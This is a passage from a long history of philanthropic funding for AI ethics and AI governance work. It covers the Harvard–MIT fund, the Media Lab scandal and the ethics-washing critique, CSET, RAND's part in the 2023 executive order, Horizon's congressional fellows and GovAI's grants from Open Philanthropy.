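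Some of the projects outlasted the grants. FAT ML began as a workshop attached to larger conferences, and the fund's $166,714 helped turn it into the main annual conference on fairness in computing, now called ACM FAccT. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, used $750,000 as seed money and had raised $25 million by the end of the grant. But the Harvard and MIT courses the fund paid for no longer seem to exist, and the two anchor institutions never developed a lasting partnership.

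When the fund launched, the donors expected it to grow as others joined. By the evaluators' count, it never did. They put the total at $26 million, which excludes Pallotta's pledge. The Media Lab's last annual grant was for 2018 and the Berkman Klein Center's was for 2019. The final project ended in 2022, and the donors did not replenish the fund.

### The Media Lab scandal and the charge of serving companies

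In August 2019 Ito acknowledged that he had accepted money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, both for the Media Lab and for his own venture funds. Epstein gave the money after pleading guilty to a child prostitution charge, and *The New Yorker* reported that Ito had taken steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records. Ito resigned from MIT and left the boards of the MacArthur Foundation and of Knight, which had been helping to fund his laboratory's work on AI ethics.

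Epstein was not one of the fund's announced donors. The Berkman Klein Center received a third annual grant, for 2019, but the Media Lab did not. The scandal may be the reason, but Etulain and colleagues do not give one, and the donors may have decided before August. The fund's other projects continued.

The scandal did more damage by drawing attention to the fund's ties with technology companies. Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who had worked in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months, left just after Ito's admission. That December, Ochigame argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technology.

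Ochigame distinguished three ways a government can treat a technology: leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict and sometimes ban it. Companies tend to accept the first two and resist the third. Ochigame thought that most well-funded research on AI ethics helped companies, because researchers asked how to make a system fairer and seldom asked whether anyone should use it.

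Ochigame's main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and which the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk scores to decide who stays in jail before trial. The draft treated the scores' flaws as technical problems that better data could fix. Research at the Media Lab had led Ochigame and several colleagues to oppose such scores altogether, and they urged Ito to leave the partnership. Ito privately agreed that it would "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member.

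The episode supports part of the charge, because a university lent its name to a position that its own researchers rejected, even though it had foundation money and could have afforded to leave the partnership. Access Now, another of the fund's grantees, left in 2020 and said it had not seen the member companies change their attitudes. But as Ochigame acknowledged, none of the large companies in the partnership sold risk scores to courts, so the case is weak evidence that they were protecting a product.

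The fund's other grants make the broader charge harder to accept. Ochigame praised several cities, including Somerville in Massachusetts, for banning facial recognition, and the fund was paying for the ACLU's campaign for such bans in that state. The fund's programme also included the Media Lab's research against risk scores. The Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center urged Massachusetts legislators to investigate the scores more thoroughly, and the legislators changed their bill accordingly. Ochigame also gave no count to support the claim about most well-funded research. A fairer criticism may be that the fund spent so little on the groups most willing to seek restrictions.

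Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment. The general argument was older than Ochigame's article, and other scholars have answered it. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had already accused companies of "ethics washing", or paying for ethical debate to delay regulation, in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) accepts that companies do this, but argues that critics make a related mistake when they treat moral philosophy as only a cover for self-regulation, because philosophy can also help people judge whether self-regulation is acceptable and what should replace it.

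The dispute is partly about what "ethics" covers. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) contrasts a broad view, which includes scholars and activists who expose and resist harm, with a narrow one, which covers mainly the work that companies promote as ethics. The ACLU's campaign counts as an achievement of tech ethics only on the broad view. Ochigame's charge fits tech ethics much better when the term is used in the narrow sense.

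Foundation money was supposed to make researchers less dependent on companies, but it did not fully separate the two. Hoffman was on Microsoft's board, and the fund's conference on fairness also took sponsorship from Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Even Ochigame's criticism appeared in a publication that Omidyar funded.

### MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar

According to The Intercept, a Microsoft grant helped start Data & Society, and a Microsoft researcher co-founded AI Now, which also took money from Google and DeepMind. Foundation grants gave both groups an alternative to tech company funding. The table shows awards made between 2017 and 2022.

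| Funder | AI Now | Data & Society |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | $1,565,000 | $1,585,000 |
| Ford Foundation | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $662,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,477,000** | **$2,535,000** |

MacArthur gave each group $1.5 million of this as general support. AI Now received its share in a single 2017 grant that lasted more than four years. MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* page lists the grant's subjects as bias and inclusion, labour, basic rights, and the safety of critical infrastructure. MacArthur also paid $55,000 for workshops where lawyers and researchers discussed court challenges to automated decisions about jobs, welfare benefits and criminal justice.

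MacArthur had supported Data & Society since 2014, when it gave $400,000 to study software that replaces human judgment in fields such as medicine and finance. The MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* page shows that the foundation's idea of the group's purpose changed. In 2016 MacArthur praised the group for encouraging informed debate instead of taking positions, but in 2018 the first aim it listed was to "challenge existing narratives about the purpose and power of technology". Smaller grants paid for more specific work, such as $41,000 in 2019 to look for wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies in New York.

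The Ford Foundation began supporting Data & Society and the AI Now Institute in 2019 and funded both for about two years. In March 2020, it raised Data & Society's grant from $650,000 to $750,000 (Ford Foundation, *General support to advance public understanding of the social implications*). Its AI Now grant funded a policy programme on rights and liberties (Ford Foundation, *Core support for AI Now Institute’s Policy Research Program*).

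Omidyar's largest contribution in these years was the $10 million for the Harvard and MIT fund. Luminate, a newer organisation founded by the Omidyar Group, took over as the donor of record. MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network later made much larger joint pledges in 2023 and 2025.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute and the European AI Fund

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds research on social policy, announced the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. The institute's stated aim is to make data and AI work for people and society. Nuffield developed the plan with partners including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, but kept the new institute inside the foundation. This arrangement at first spared the staff the annual search for money that had occupied CSER, but it left them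 dependent on one funder, which could in principle close the institute without consulting anyone else.

One of the institute's early projects was a Citizens' Biometrics Council. In 2020 it brought together 50 members of the public, who questioned experts on facial recognition and similar technologies and then made recommendations.

Several foundations, including Luminate, Mozilla and the Open Society Foundations, pooled money to start the European AI Fund in 2020. The European Commission was then preparing its AI Act, and technology companies had far more staff in Brussels than civil society groups did. The fund aimed to help these groups take part in the debate, and it gave many of them their first chance to pay someone to work on AI. It supported their capacity to respond to legislation more than it supported academic research, so it resembled the Harvard and MIT fund's small advocacy programme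 more than that fund's large university grants.

### Why these funders made different grants

The funders in this section mostly began with harms they believed were already happening. The Harvard and MIT fund, later called the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, looked for the most important "near-term arenas" where people were using AI. During the pandemic, MacArthur planned $1.6 million in grants, partly so that contact-tracing apps would respect civil rights (MacArthur Foundation's *Ensuring COVID-19 Tech Responses Advance Equity, Protect Civil Rights and Liberties*). The apps were arriving within months, so a five-year research project would have finished too late to influence them.

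A funder worried about catastrophe can agree that these harms are real and still put its money elsewhere. If the ACLU's $500,000 instead paid for work that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, at about $63 each, before counting future generations. Eight local bans on face surveillance would be unlikely to do as much good. But if the reduction were one in a billion, each life would cost about $63,000. No one can tell which figure is closer to the truth, while anyone can check whether a city council has passed a ban.

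Working on present harms also makes it easier to know which laws to support. Open Philanthropy held back from promoting many policies because it was unsure whether they would do more good than harm, while the ACLU's funders believed face surveillance was harmful and could pay for a campaign at once. But such confidence can be misplaced. Judging by the Virginia sentencing study, a campaign against all risk scores might reduce discrimination but also lead to more low-risk people being jailed.

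These funders also treat the people affected by a technology as experts on it. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* strategy, updated in 2022, seeks research in which people from marginalised communities are "valued in, centered in, and driving knowledge production". A welfare claimant may know that a program has wrongly stopped a payment long before a researcher finds the error. Funders who take this view give general support to community groups and to organisations led by the people affected. Funders who want to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened cannot consult its survivors, so they rely more on forecasters and technical specialists.

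Most of the money still went to established institutions. Only six of the Harvard and MIT fund's 39 grantees were outside the United States, and Etulain and colleagues concluded that the fund could have done more for diversity. MacArthur made its own technology grants by invitation only, so community groups its staff did not know had no formal way to apply.

The third shared idea is that civil society should act as a counterweight to companies. Mike Kubzansky, then head of Omidyar Network, argued that a philanthropy able to fill crucial gaps does not "need as much money as the big dogs" (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025). This is a reason to fund journalists who investigate companies, lawyers who sue them and researchers who don't need their money. Funders who hold this view can also seek influence from the inside. In 2024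 Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic with the stated aim of maintaining the company's ethical commitments.

The two kinds of funder sometimes chose the same recipients. The Harvard and MIT fund gave $250,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI, for surveys and forecasts of what experts and the public think about AI. It gave the same amount to New America, a Washington think tank, for DigiChina, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Two US government commissions on China cited DigiChina's work, so money for AI ethics also paid for work that informed the debate on national security.

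## Money for national security research in Washington, 2014 to 2023

Some funders set out to reach security officials directly, whereas DigiChina had reached them with money meant for AI ethics. The Hewlett Foundation began funding research on cybersecurity policy in 2014. Open Philanthropy made small grants to Washington think tanks from 2017 and paid for a new think tank at Georgetown University in 2019. It was unsure which AI laws would do more good than harm, so it mostly funded research, training and advice that officials could use whichever policies they chose. By 2023 its money also supported staff in Congress and federal agencies, and reporters had begun to ask whose interests those staff served.

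### The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative

In March 2014 the Hewlett Foundation's board approved a five-year, $20 million Cyber Initiative. Governments and companies were already spending vast sums on defending computers against attack. But the foundation said that hardly anyone was considering the lasting consequences of those defences, and that few people had the training to do so. The initiative was to support independent institutions, bring together experts from different sectors and persuade other funders to join.

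Hewlett then more than tripled its cybersecurity budget because of a tax rule. American private foundations at the time paid a 2 percent tax on investment income, but only 1 percent in years when they gave away enough compared with previous years. During the summer, Hewlett found that it had to spend up to $50 million more by 31 December to keep the lower rate. It put $5 million into aid for the Ebola outbreak in Africa and $45 million into cybersecurity, with $15 million each going to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Hewlett described the new total of $65 million as the largest private commitment to the field so far.

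The tax deadline also affected who received the money. Hewlett favoured universities because it wanted analysts who were independent of government and industry, but it also needed institutions that could use $15 million well at short notice. It invited only these three to apply; a year-long contest like the Leverhulme Trust's would have missed the deadline.

Hewlett gave another $2.2 million that year to think tanks, including CNAS, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* reports that Hewlett had awarded $67 million through 2017 and a renewal then raised its total commitment to more than $130 million over ten years.

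At first, very little of this money was for AI governance. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, MIT would study how large computer systems protect themselves and why they sometimes fail. Stanford would study trustworthiness and the unexpected effects of new technology, and Berkeley's new Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity would assess the directions cybersecurity might take.

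The Berkeley cybersecurity centre's remit was broad enough to include AI, and it later set up an AI Security Initiative. By 2021 the centre had attracted Open Philanthropy's interest. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* records a $300,000 grant that July to a charity that supports university researchers, for work on AI safety standards, and mentions another grant to the Berkeley centre for related work. Standards suited a cybersecurity centre because security specialists already relied on agreed procedures for finding and managing risks.

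Hewlett expected its university centres to give other funders "places to start building", and seven years later a funder with different concerns built on the one at Berkeley. But Hewlett did not plan the move into AI, and its $15 million should not count as AI governance funding just because the centre later took up the subject.

### The founding of CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. This was more than twice what the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund gave to its 39 grantees combined. CSET was to give the US government nonpartisan technical advice, starting with AI and security.

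Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that if AI continued to progress quickly, officials would face more frequent demands to fund or regulate it. Their decisions could greatly change the risks, but the right decisions would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted knowledgeable advisers to be available when officials had to decide, much as Carnegie and MacArthur had nuclear experts ready in 1991.

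Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to a national security organisation partly to make national security thinking more cautious. It thought security officials often focused too much on keeping America's technology ahead of its rivals'. A lead over China would not stop an AI system from malfunctioning, or prevent dangers that arise from the way several countries' systems and plans interact, such as an arms race or a first strike by a government that fears losing its weapons if it waits. Open Philanthropy believed that single-mindedly pursuing superiority could make both kinds of risk much worse.

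Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET depended heavily on the center's founder, Jason Matheny. He had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. He had also worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that promotes meat grown from cells. Open Philanthropy thought he was respected in government and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It had asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about his reputation, but those conversations were confidential, so readers could not verify its account of them.

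Matheny's team included William Hannas, formerly the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Helen Toner, the director of strategy. Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Open Philanthropy disclosed Toner's earlier job but did not discuss whether having a former colleague on the team had affected its judgment. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant, and CSET's staff reviewed the explanation of it before publication.

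Open Philanthropy had several reservations about supporting CSET. Advanced AI might still be too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice about it. CSET might also provoke the premature regulation that Karnofsky had feared in 2016, although Open Philanthropy believed the centre's staff shared this worry. New organisations also tend to have unexpected problems. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.

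Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, left for the Biden White House in 2021, two years into Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to the center. Open Philanthropy continued to fund CSET, recommending $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August, both as general support. By then Dewey Murdick, who had run CSET's data science team, was its director. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, gives a slightly higher figure for the August grant. Murdick told the paper that the first grant had been a risk and the new one was "validation funding". CSET had produced more than 120 reports by that time, with help from over 70 student research assistants.

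Open Philanthropy's three grants come to $101.9 million, close to the total for Hewlett's ten-year initiative. CSET had few other sources of money, so it was not financially independent of Open Philanthropy, despite its university name and nonpartisan mission. The Hoya names only two other funders, Hewlett and the Public Interest Technology University Network. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a later one-year grant of $275,000, which would have covered only a small part of the centre's costs.

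### What CSET's work on talent can be traced to

Remco Zwetsloot, who had a doctorate in political science, helped launch CSET and led its research on the AI workforce. In *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), he and three colleagues reported that around two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities had been born abroad. They argued that the country should make it easier for these students to stay. In October 2023 President Biden directed federal departments to speed up visas for AI experts, as part of a broad executive order on AI.

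The Georgetown grant paid for the research, but its influence on the visa policy is much harder to establish. Universities and technology companies had asked for easier immigration long before CSET existed, and the national commission on which Matheny served had also recommended it. CSET may have supplied better numbers for an argument that officials already accepted. Showing a larger effect would require evidence from the people who wrote the order, such as an early draft that changed after they read the study.

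Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he was also helping to hire CSET's staff in 2019. Many applicants understood AI well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky hires. It was often easier to teach a policy specialist the basics of AI. Zwetsloot tried to send the technical applicants to training programmes but found very few.

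That experience led to a fellowship programme, which Open Philanthropy incubated in 2021 and Zwetsloot turned into the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Zwetsloot has described this connection himself. Horizon might still have started without CSET, since TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) already ran similar fellowships that someone could have copied. But Zwetsloot would not have encountered the problem in the same way, and he got to know Open Philanthropy because it was CSET's main funder.

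### Small grants to think tanks

Open Philanthropy's smaller grants in Washington cost about 5 percent as much as its first grant to CSET, but they show more precisely what it wanted officials to learn.

| Recipient | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson Center | 2018 and 2020 | $1,264,980 | Seminars on AI policy |
| CNAS, for Richard Danzig | 2017 and 2018 | $660,352 | A report on technological risk, and talks to officials |
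| WestExec | 2020 | $540,000 | A report on how the Pentagon tests AI |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | 2020 | $118,307 | Planning for projects on AI accidents |
| CNAS, for Paul Scharre | 2020 | $116,744 | Projects on AI and security |
| CISAC, Stanford | 2020 | $67,000 | Planning for projects on AI accidents |
| Andrew Lohn, at RAND and directly | 2020 | $45,751 | Research on the reliability of AI |
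| **Total** | | **$2,813,134** | |

Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had already drafted his report, *Technology Roulette*, when Open Philanthropy recommended a first grant of $260,000 in August 2017. The money let him revise and publish the report, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. *Technology Roulette* argued that technological superiority is not the same as security. Toner, who still worked for Open Philanthropy at the time, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy made it mainly because it agreed with Danzig and thought his experience put him in a good position to persuade the security community. According to Open Philanthropy, a renewal of $400,352 paid Danzig to take the argument to more American officials and to security leaders abroad.

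Open Philanthropy cited *Technology Roulette* when it explained the reasons for the CSET grant in 2019, and disclosed that it had funded outreach about the report. Still, an official who met Danzig's argument in a CNAS report, a speech and then the work of a new Georgetown centre might have thought these were three independent sources, although the same donor was supporting all of them.

Lohn studied assurance, which means establishing how reliable an AI system is before anyone depends on it. This is difficult even in simple cases. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if the trials resemble real use. A program that recognises vehicles perfectly in photographs of deserts may fail in snow. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $30,751 for Lohn to explore the state of assurance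 methods, and gave Lohn $15,000 to write a paper on the robustness of AI in systems where a failure could kill people.

WestExec, a consulting firm, produced a report on the same subject aimed at the Pentagon. Open Philanthropy says its $540,000 grant covered writing and distributing the report, which dealt with the policy, procedures and funding for testing deep learning systems. The report came out in October 2020. Its co-authors included Michèle Flournoy, a WestExec co-founder who had been the Defense Department's head of policy under President Obama, and Avril Haines, who became director of national intelligence three months later. The grant was 36 times what Lohn received for a paper, and some of the difference presumably reflects the cost of hiring people whom senior officials will listen to.

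Assurance suited a funder that was unsure which policies would help, because people who agreed on little else could support better testing. A general wants weapons that work as expected, and someone worried about human extinction wants everyone to know how hard AI is to control. Better tests might encourage the Pentagon to use AI in more weapons, but it might have done so anyway with poor tests.

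The WestExec project was also unusual because it was a contract. Open Philanthropy said it typically does not publish pages about contracts but made an exception for this one. Its public list of grants may therefore omit other contracted work.

Open Philanthropy also made two planning grants in 2020, one to CSIS and one to Stanford's CISAC, to explore possible projects on AI accidents "in the context of technology competition". A planning grant lets a funder see what an organisation would do before offering it more money, and costs little if the ideas are poor. CNAS received a separate grant of $101,187 for a working group on the risks of militarised AI. Open Philanthropy lists this grant alongside Scharre's.

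The Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, worked on educating officials. Its first award, of $400,000, paid for two years of seminars that Open Philanthropy hoped would also "identify and empower influential experts". The seminars grew into a training programme for congressional staff and other policymakers. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* records $2,011,251 for two more years of the programme. The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* describes its core as six weekly seminars on questions such as how neural networks work and what AI will mean for national security. Participants also do an interactive exercise.

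### Eric Schmidt's giving

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had more direct access to government than Open Philanthropy did. He chaired the national commission on AI until it finished its work in 2021. In its final report, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to compete with China in AI and called for far more public spending on research. That October Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation with him as its sole donor, to continue the commission's work. It took on some of the commission's staff, including the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, who ran it.

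Schmidt and his wife Wendy also gave through Schmidt Futures, which they founded in 2017. In February 2022 it announced AI2050, a programme that would spend $125 million over five years on academic research. Applicants were to imagine that AI had turned out very well by 2050, and to work on the problems that people would have had to solve to get there. Some of these problems concerned governance, but others concerned AI's technical abilities or its use in science, so only part of the $125 million counts as funding for AI governance.

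In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House science office. The office's lawyers had raised ethical concerns because Schmidt had investments in technologies that the office dealt with. Schmidt Futures defended its support as help for an office that had long lacked money. Open Philanthropy faced a similar complaint the following year, but Schmidt's case was simpler. He was an active technology investor with strong public views on AI policy, and his organisation was helping to staff the office that advised the president on it.

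### RAND and the executive order

Open Philanthropy gave RAND much more money after Matheny became its president in 2022. It had given $30,751 for Lohn's research in 2020. In 2023 it gave $16 million, which Matheny could spend as he chose. He used the first $5.5 million, in April, for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy cited his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House as a reason for the gift. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, which went to the training programme and research fund as well as RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

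Karnofsky had recommended in 2016 backing trusted leaders with few conditions. Open Philanthropy did this with Matheny, so it did not choose RAND's individual studies. It gave him a separate $14 million on similar terms for biosecurity, and its *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later $6 million for RAND's work on technology and security.

President Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Besides the visa provisions, it required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In December Politico reported that RAND had played a large part in drafting it. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest public statement of the charge in a 2024 letter to Matheny. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND's staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially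 for the section with the reporting rules. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023.

In response, RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND existed to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND later told Fox News that Matheny, its president, had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided expertise when policymakers asked for it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny had told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed an executive action expected the following week. These accounts can all be true if RAND's researchers helped with the order and Matheny did not.

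RAND therefore seems to have influenced the order, but it is less clear how much of that influence depended on Open Philanthropy's money. The October gift came too late to pay for most of the work. The April gift could have paid for some of it, but RAND had advised the government since the 1940s and might have contributed to the order anyway. Cruz's letter is also partisan and contains at least one serious mistake. It calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from a Facebook fortune.

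Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Matheny had been a member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. A reporting rule would have required some work from both companies, so it is not obvious that they benefited from it. Cruz, however, argued that the order as a whole protected established firms from competitors.

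Leaders of the House science committee from both parties had a more modest concern. On 14 December 2023 they wrote to NIST, the government's standards agency, about its new AI Safety Institute. They feared that the institute might fund outside organisations whose research was not transparent, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that the committee had invited the heads of RAND and CSET to testify at a hearing on AI earlier that year.

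### Horizon's fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon fellowship began as an Open Philanthropy programme. In its 2021 call for applicants, Open Philanthropy offered training and full funding to people who wanted to try policy work on AI or biotechnology. Fellows could work in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Most placements would last a year, with the chance of a second.

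Horizon, which became a separate nonprofit in 2022, kept this basic design. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training and then look for a host that will accept them. Horizon pays most of them $105,000 a year, and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he did not want to pay much more, because he was looking for people who would later accept a government salary.

Hosts had good reason to accept fellows. Open Philanthropy noted in 2021 that TechCongress had received seven offers for each of its fellows, and that about 100 offices had wanted the AAAS's 30 congressional fellows. Those figures show strong demand for technical staff, but a congressional office with a tight budget would want many kinds of help if someone else paid for it.

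In October 2023 Politico reported where the fellows had gone, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings for Fortune. More than a dozen people paid with Open Philanthropy's money were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

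Some critics thought the fellows would draw Congress toward distant catastrophes and away from rules on present harms, while others saw a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write laws about itself. The researcher Deborah Raji argued that licensing would favour the few companies able to meet its requirements, including those with ties to Open Philanthropy. Raji's comments appear in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article that draws on Politico's reporting, published in the conservative magazine The New American.

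Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, but only until they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in selecting, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said that he had run the project independently from the beginning, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon also refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policies. On fellows from AI companies, Zwetsloot pointed out that some of the companies' critics are former employees.

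These replies are more convincing for the later fellows than for the first group. The 2021 call went out under Open Philanthropy's name and sought people with interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy was to pay some fellows directly, and a placement could be renewed only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow, and the host all agreed. Zwetsloot may have made the day-to-day decisions, but the funder had set the terms. As with FLI's grants, those terms could affect the work without any pressure, by attracting applicants who already shared the funder's concerns.

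Stretton's description of the fellows as the industry's staff is harder to support. Most of them did not come to Congress on an AI company's payroll, and their main known funder also paid for research on how AI could go badly wrong. The funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic were a good reason to disclose the funding clearly, but they do not show that the fellows worked for the companies.

Horizon's later accounts make it hard to tell how much it still depends on Open Philanthropy. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an entry in Grantable's fundraising database, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, based on tax filings. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another $17.4 million came through three large sponsors of donor-advised funds, so the original donors are unknown and Open Philanthropy's share could be well above 39 percent. Horizon told the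 Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, and one named supporter is the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a conservative technology investor.

The best evidence on what fellows did comes from individual cases, and it is mixed. One fellow helped run the federal programme that mailed free Covid-19 tests to homes. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon's own profiles describe a fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department. Many effective altruists favour those controls, but so do many security officials with no ties to Horizon. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

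*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Horizon selects people who intend to do so, and some would have found such jobs without it. But the fellows' careers may outlast the policies that first worried the critics. When President Trump revoked the executive order on AI in January 2025, former fellows were already working in government on government salaries.

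## The Centre for the Governance of AI: from an Oxford programme to an independent organisation

Horizon's fellows study AI so that they can work in government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trains people for similar jobs, but it grew out of a research group that the political scientist Allan Dafoe directed at Yale from 2016. The group moved to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), left the university in 2021 and gained its own legal status in 2024. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

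Open Philanthropy has been the centre's largest funder, though its grants are recorded under more than one name. Its list for the Centre for the Governance of AI contains ten grants from 2020 to February 2025, totalling $12,994,152. The list omits two earlier grants to universities for Dafoe's work and a later grant of $2.8 million, which bring the total to about $16.5 million.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

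| Date | Amount | Legal recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $299,320 | Yale University | Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI |
| 2018 | $429,770 | University of Oxford | The same research, at FHI |
| 2020 | $450,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | General support, intended for three visiting researchers |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Field-building over two years |
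| September 2022 | $50,532 | Fiscal sponsor | A workshop for experts on computing power |
| 2022 or 2023 | $19,200 | Fiscal sponsor | A research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | Fiscal sponsor | General support |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | GovAI or its sponsor | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | GovAI or its sponsor | General support over three years |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | GovAI or its sponsor | General support over two years |
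| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | GovAI | General support, in two grants |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | GovAI | Field-building |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | GovAI | General support |
| **Total** | **$16,523,242** | | |

The grant pages from 2022 onward name only GovAI, so the recipients in those rows are inferred from its legal position at the time.

The true total is higher. Open Philanthropy's large 2018 award to FHI was partly meant to "retain and attract talent" in the institute's AI governance programme, but the programme's share is not public. That share may have been the group's main income at Oxford. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) also mentions an award from the previous month without giving the amount. No award after June 2025 appears to be public.

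A grant's listed date can also be wrong for part of the money. Open Philanthropy's page for its May 2023 grant listed $1.5 million after an update in March 2024. By July 2024 the amount had doubled to $3 million, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023). Between the two updates, GovAI was expecting a new commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for two years. The increase was probably part of that commitment, so a count of funding by year should assign about half of the grant to 2024.

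Nearly 60 percent of the total came in the nine months from October 2024 to June 2025. More than three-quarters was general support, so the grant pages are much clearer about who received the money than about how it was spent.

### Why the recipient kept changing

Yale employed Dafoe in 2017, so Open Philanthropy paid Yale, although Dafoe was about to spend part of the next year in Oxford. The money covered Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance, two full-time research assistants, conferences and travel. The next year, Open Philanthropy gave £323,646 directly to Oxford to continue the work at FHI.

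Oxford imposed a freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Open Philanthropy made its grant that year through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps university research groups with tasks their universities find difficult or slow. Open Philanthropy reported that GovAI would use the money to host two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. It did not explain why it used BERI, but the freeze is a likely reason, since a charity can pay for a visit without the university having to create a job.

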